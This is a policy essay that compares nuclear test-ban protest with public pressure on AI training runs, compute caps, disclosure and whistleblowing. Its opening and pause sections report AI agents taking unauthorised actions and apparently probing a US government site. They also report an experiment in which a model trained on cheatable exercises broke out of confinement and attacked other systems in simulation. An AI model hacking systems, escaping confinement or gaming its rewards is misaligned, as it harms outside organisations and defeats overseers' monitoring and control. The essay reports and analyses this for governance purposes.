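Outsiders have managed part of the tracing. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it. Even if Transluce was right, it had identified only a company, not a training run. Similarly, chemists who found strontium-90 in milk in the 1950s could not say whose bombs it came from.

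An experiment by Anthropic suggests that dangerous behaviour can be better traced to something specific in a model's training. Its researchers trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its confinement and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. However, Anthropic does not think that cheating was the only cause of the real incidents.

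But only a company with its own earlier models and exercises can easily run this comparison. Japanese laboratories could analyse the ash from Castle Bravo without American help because it had fallen on a Japanese boat. Nobody outside Anthropic holds comparable evidence, so the public would have to trust the company to investigate itself.

### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave technical reasons for their pauses. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, that it had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, until 28 August. While that run was on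 hold, OpenAI said it first wanted "more evidence of alignment", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI gave a narrower reason for the September pause, which was that its safety case had wrongly assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

Anthropic gave similar reasons, telling Axios that it had needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

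Neither company listed public pressure among its reasons. Anthropic came closest. It noted "increasing discussion about pacing the frontier" and said that many of its employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter in favour of coordinated pacing. But it treated both as separate from its own pauses, which it described as decisions to put safety ahead of speed within the company.

This silence proves little by itself, because a company, like a president, may prefer to present a concession as its own idea. The pauses also followed a lot of bad publicity, and Condon reported that by September lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down. A page from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, describes one proposed response, an AI Kill Switch Act.

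Anthropic's earlier actions are more informative, because it discarded work in February and froze its exercises in April, before the summer's incidents and without any public outcry. AI companies evidently interrupt training for technical reasons even without public attention, and the later pauses fit that pattern. In an August post, OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pauses. But the companies' own safety and security staff had reason to want them, whereas Eisenhower halted nuclear tests in 1958 against the wishes of his weapons experts. No private record has yet shown an AI executive stopping a run for fear of customers or voters.

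Public attention may have done more to get the pauses disclosed. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Because so many outsiders knew of the problem, a pause would have been harder to keep secret and more embarrassing if it leaked.

### A harm that people could measure

Parents in St. Louis could look up how much strontium-90 was in their milk, but a large training run leaves nothing in anyone's body. Most Americans expect AI to cause job losses, but these build up slowly and have many causes, so a worker could hardly show that she lost her job because of one run. Developers also have trouble measuring the danger. Anthropic has admitted that it later found more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had indicated.

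If companies had to report every unauthorised action by an AI agent, newspapers could track the total as they once tracked radioactivity in milk, which might give the public something to follow. But the total would depend partly on how hard each company looked. OpenAI found many of its incidents by going back through old records, so a company that searched thoroughly would look worse than one that did not search at all. The total would also reflect how people used and tested the models, as well as how the company had trained them.

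The protests against Chirac's tests suggest that people do not always need a measurement to protest if they have another grievance, such as a broken promise. That strengthens the case that an AI training run could provoke protest, but it replaces the third premise instead of supporting it.

### A demand simple enough to check

"No tests in the atmosphere" was easy to understand, and an explosion in the atmosphere plainly broke the rule. A compute cap would have a number in place of an explosion. Scher and colleagues propose two limits, measured in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs:

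| Computation in one run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The rule is short enough to put on a placard, but the public can't see how many operations a company performs, and people would also have to know what counts as one run. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning for certain models, but smaller training and evaluation work soon continued, so a simple yes or no would not have told a protester whether the company was still training.

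Some campaigners avoid the problem by demanding a complete stop. A commenter on *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* prefers "stop" to "regulate" because "it takes less dexterity to wield a hammer than scalpel". A complete stop is easier to explain, but companies would have to give up far more, and inspectors would still have to distinguish training from other uses of the same chips.

Baker (2023) suggests in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspecting AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if researchers first develop ways to do it without exposing commercial or military secrets. Governments overcame similar worries when nearly all of them agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones, so AI inspections could start small.

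Baker's argument supports a cap that inspectors can check. For informal enforcement to work, citizens would also have to believe the inspectors. Seismologists in many countries can examine seismic records for themselves, but a finding about a training run would rest on confidential access to one company's machines.

### Who could punish a company

Boycotts and local votes give the public little influence over what AI companies train. Staff have more influence, because a company needs their skills to carry out a training run.

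Staff can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It had suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security officers had asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three disputed this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

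Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, other employees have learned that contact with outside evaluators can end a career, and the three said they feared colleagues would speak less freely. The three also published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, so the dismissals gave their concerns more publicity. That is some evidence for the fifth premise, but no company has yet abandoned a run because its staff refused to work on it. The Soviet authorities faced a more serious threat in 1989, when coal miners in Karaganda were ready to strike.

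Campaigners have also lacked powerful allies. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a key reason to doubt that protests could bring about a pause. By September 2026, though, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. They may be motivated by wanting a rule that would bind their competitors rather than by fear of the public.

### When a rival refuses

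President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Scher and colleagues, however, think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the gap between the two countries' models at about seven months.

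OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days and stopped only some of its work. They show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, but they provide little evidence about a cap that would last for years.

Competition between companies has already weakened one promise to pause training. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models became more powerful than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled the pledge back in February 2026, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone.

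Support for an AI limit could collapse, as American support for nuclear restraint did in 1961. Campaigners could reduce this risk by asking for a limit that also binds China. Protest in the United States could then push the government to negotiate, but American companies would be free to continue until China agreed.

Finke expects great powers to keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations if they cannot switch off each other's computers. He assumes that governments that sign would fear AI roughly as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That is a lot to assume while the American president thinks fears of AI are overblown.

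### How others have compared AI with nuclear testing

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons became common in 2023, after leading scientists signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the head of the United Nations then proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a body modelled on the American regulator of nuclear power plants. Both proposals were for official bodies and gave the public little role.

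Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and grouped them into four categories: early control of new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Public protest is not a category, even though it helped to produce the treaties that some of these works praise.

Writers who favour comparing AI with nuclear technology point out that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a vast scale. Those who doubt the comparison reply that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy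 would not work for AI.

Some proposals for restraining AI refer directly to test bans. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher included agreements to stop "certain kinds of testing" among his precedents. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew instead on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons. A commenter on *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* thought that stopping AI now would be like trying to stop the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, if it had also had a profit motive.

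The Manhattan Project comparison shows a weakness in the test ban precedent. A nuclear test gives a government information about a weapon, while a training run produces the model itself. People who protest after a nuclear test can hope to prevent the next one, but by the time protesters learn about a finished training run, the company already has the model. If the company has published it, nobody can recall the copies.

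*Efficacy of AI Activism* roughly estimates that protest accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of the influence on Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, but only 5 to 15 per cent of the influence on the treaties that followed. These figures are one writer's judgement, but the drop matches earlier campaigners' difficulty in turning a leader's change of tone into a binding rule.

### One run in three versions

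Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much computation as any model before it. The run and the model are the same in each version of this example below.

In the first, the company keeps the run secret. A former employee tells a newspaper about it eight months later, when millions of people are already using the model and like it. Some readers are angry that the company hid the run, but few want to give up the model, and it is too late to stop the run.

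In the second, the company had publicly promised not to train anything so large before 2030. It now announces it will start in three months. Nobody has been harmed, but the company has broken a clear promise and given its opponents a date. Staff can resign before the run begins, customers can threaten to leave, and reporters can count down to the start. This is close to what Chirac did in June 1995.

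In the third version, the company has made no promise and attracted little notice. A year after the run, agents built on the model disable equipment in several hospitals and 40 people die. Investigators find that the model learned the behaviour during training. The public is much angrier than in the other versions, but people may demand safer hospital computers or a ban on agents in medicine rather than limits on training.

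Writers disagree about how much such a disaster would change. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* responds to the argument that governments failed to take the threat of pandemics seriously even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The post instead compares an AI disaster with the history of American nuclear power, whose opponents had warned for years that it was unsafe. The nuclear comparison is better on attribution, because a reactor, unlike a virus, has an owner. But people threatened by a nearby reactor want that same reactor closed, whereas the people in the hospital example never dealt with the company's training systems.

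Some invented numbers show how each version would affect the company's decision whether to start. In this example, the company would gain 3 by going ahead. As in the earlier inequality, it holds back if the penalty it expects is larger than that gain.

| Version | Chance of the penalty | Size of the penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Run goes ahead |
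| Announced breach of a pledge | 1 | 4 | 4 | Restraint |
| Traceable deaths | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Run goes ahead |

The deaths would bring by far the largest penalty, but the company sees only a one in a hundred chance that they will happen and be traced to the run. The penalty for breaking the promise is much smaller but certain. A disaster could still deter later runs by making executives think another one more likely. But to prevent the first dangerous run, campaigners would do better to rely on a clear promise that the company can't break unnoticed.

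### What could make a run news

A disclosure law could require companies to announce every run above a certain size before starting it, which would bring most runs closer to the announced version of the thought experiment. The approvals in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would at least leave a record of each large run, although a government could keep the record secret. But if companies announced dozens of runs a year, reporters would soon ignore most of them, much as they ignored most underground nuclear tests in the 1970s.

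Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides, and Scher and colleagues include them among their ways of detecting forbidden research. They would be most useful if the law protected them and they could describe a clear breach. The public can easily understand a report that a training run has passed a legal limit. But a researcher who is worried about a model's internal design, as the three researchers fired from OpenAI were, has to explain the design first and may have to reveal trade secrets to do it.

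Campaigners could also focus on a particular data centre as the site of a training run, much as Greenpeace drew attention to Mururoa by sailing there. They would first have to interest residents in the run itself, as residents' main complaints are about noise and bills.

A public pledge would probably help most if it included a number and a date. The promises of 2026 included neither. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and nobody else could judge that confidence. Anthropic's older pledge also depended on the company's own view of whether it could control its models, and the company was free to rewrite the pledge.

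People can object to something before it has hurt anyone. *Efficacy of AI Activism* roughly estimates that protest accounted for 30 to 60 per cent of the influence behind the cancellation of SCoPEx, an experiment related to proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents objected to what such experiments might lead to. A very large training run could provoke the same objection if people heard about it in time.

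### What a compute cap would still allow

Companies that obeyed a cap would look for the nearest permitted substitute, as governments did when they moved nuclear tests underground. The draft limit of 10^24 operations is low enough to give them a strong reason to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that training two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 and 5 times that many operations.

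A company could split a training run that exceeds a cap into several smaller runs. If it did five runs of 10^24 operations, each continuing from the model that the last one produced, it would in effect have done a single run of 5 × 10^24, so the cap would have to count all the computation used to train a model. Five separate models, each trained from scratch, would be a weaker substitute, although the company could train each for a different kind of work.

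A company under a cap could also use more computation after training. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which do better at mathematics and coding because they take time to work through a problem. The company could let a permitted model work longer on each question or run many copies together. This would also need large data centres, so people living beside one might notice no difference.

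Better methods and data are the hardest substitute to limit. Finke points out that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below what companies commonly use, because these improvements would continue. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After t years, a cap of C operations allows what would have needed

C × 2^t

operations at the start. With C at 10^24, that comes to 8 × 10^24 after three years, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The company would have obeyed the cap throughout.

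Good substitutes for larger training runs make a cap easier to obey, so modest public pressure might be enough to sustain one. But the public would benefit less than it did from the move to underground testing, because a model made more powerful by better methods could be just as dangerous as one made more powerful by a larger run.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods as well as the size of training runs. They would also ban keeping more than 16 advanced chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. These rules would close off most of the substitutes, but a company would have to give up much more of its progress, so deterring a breach would take a larger penalty. The public would also find a breach harder to notice, since a researcher might need only a small computer to work on a forbidden method.
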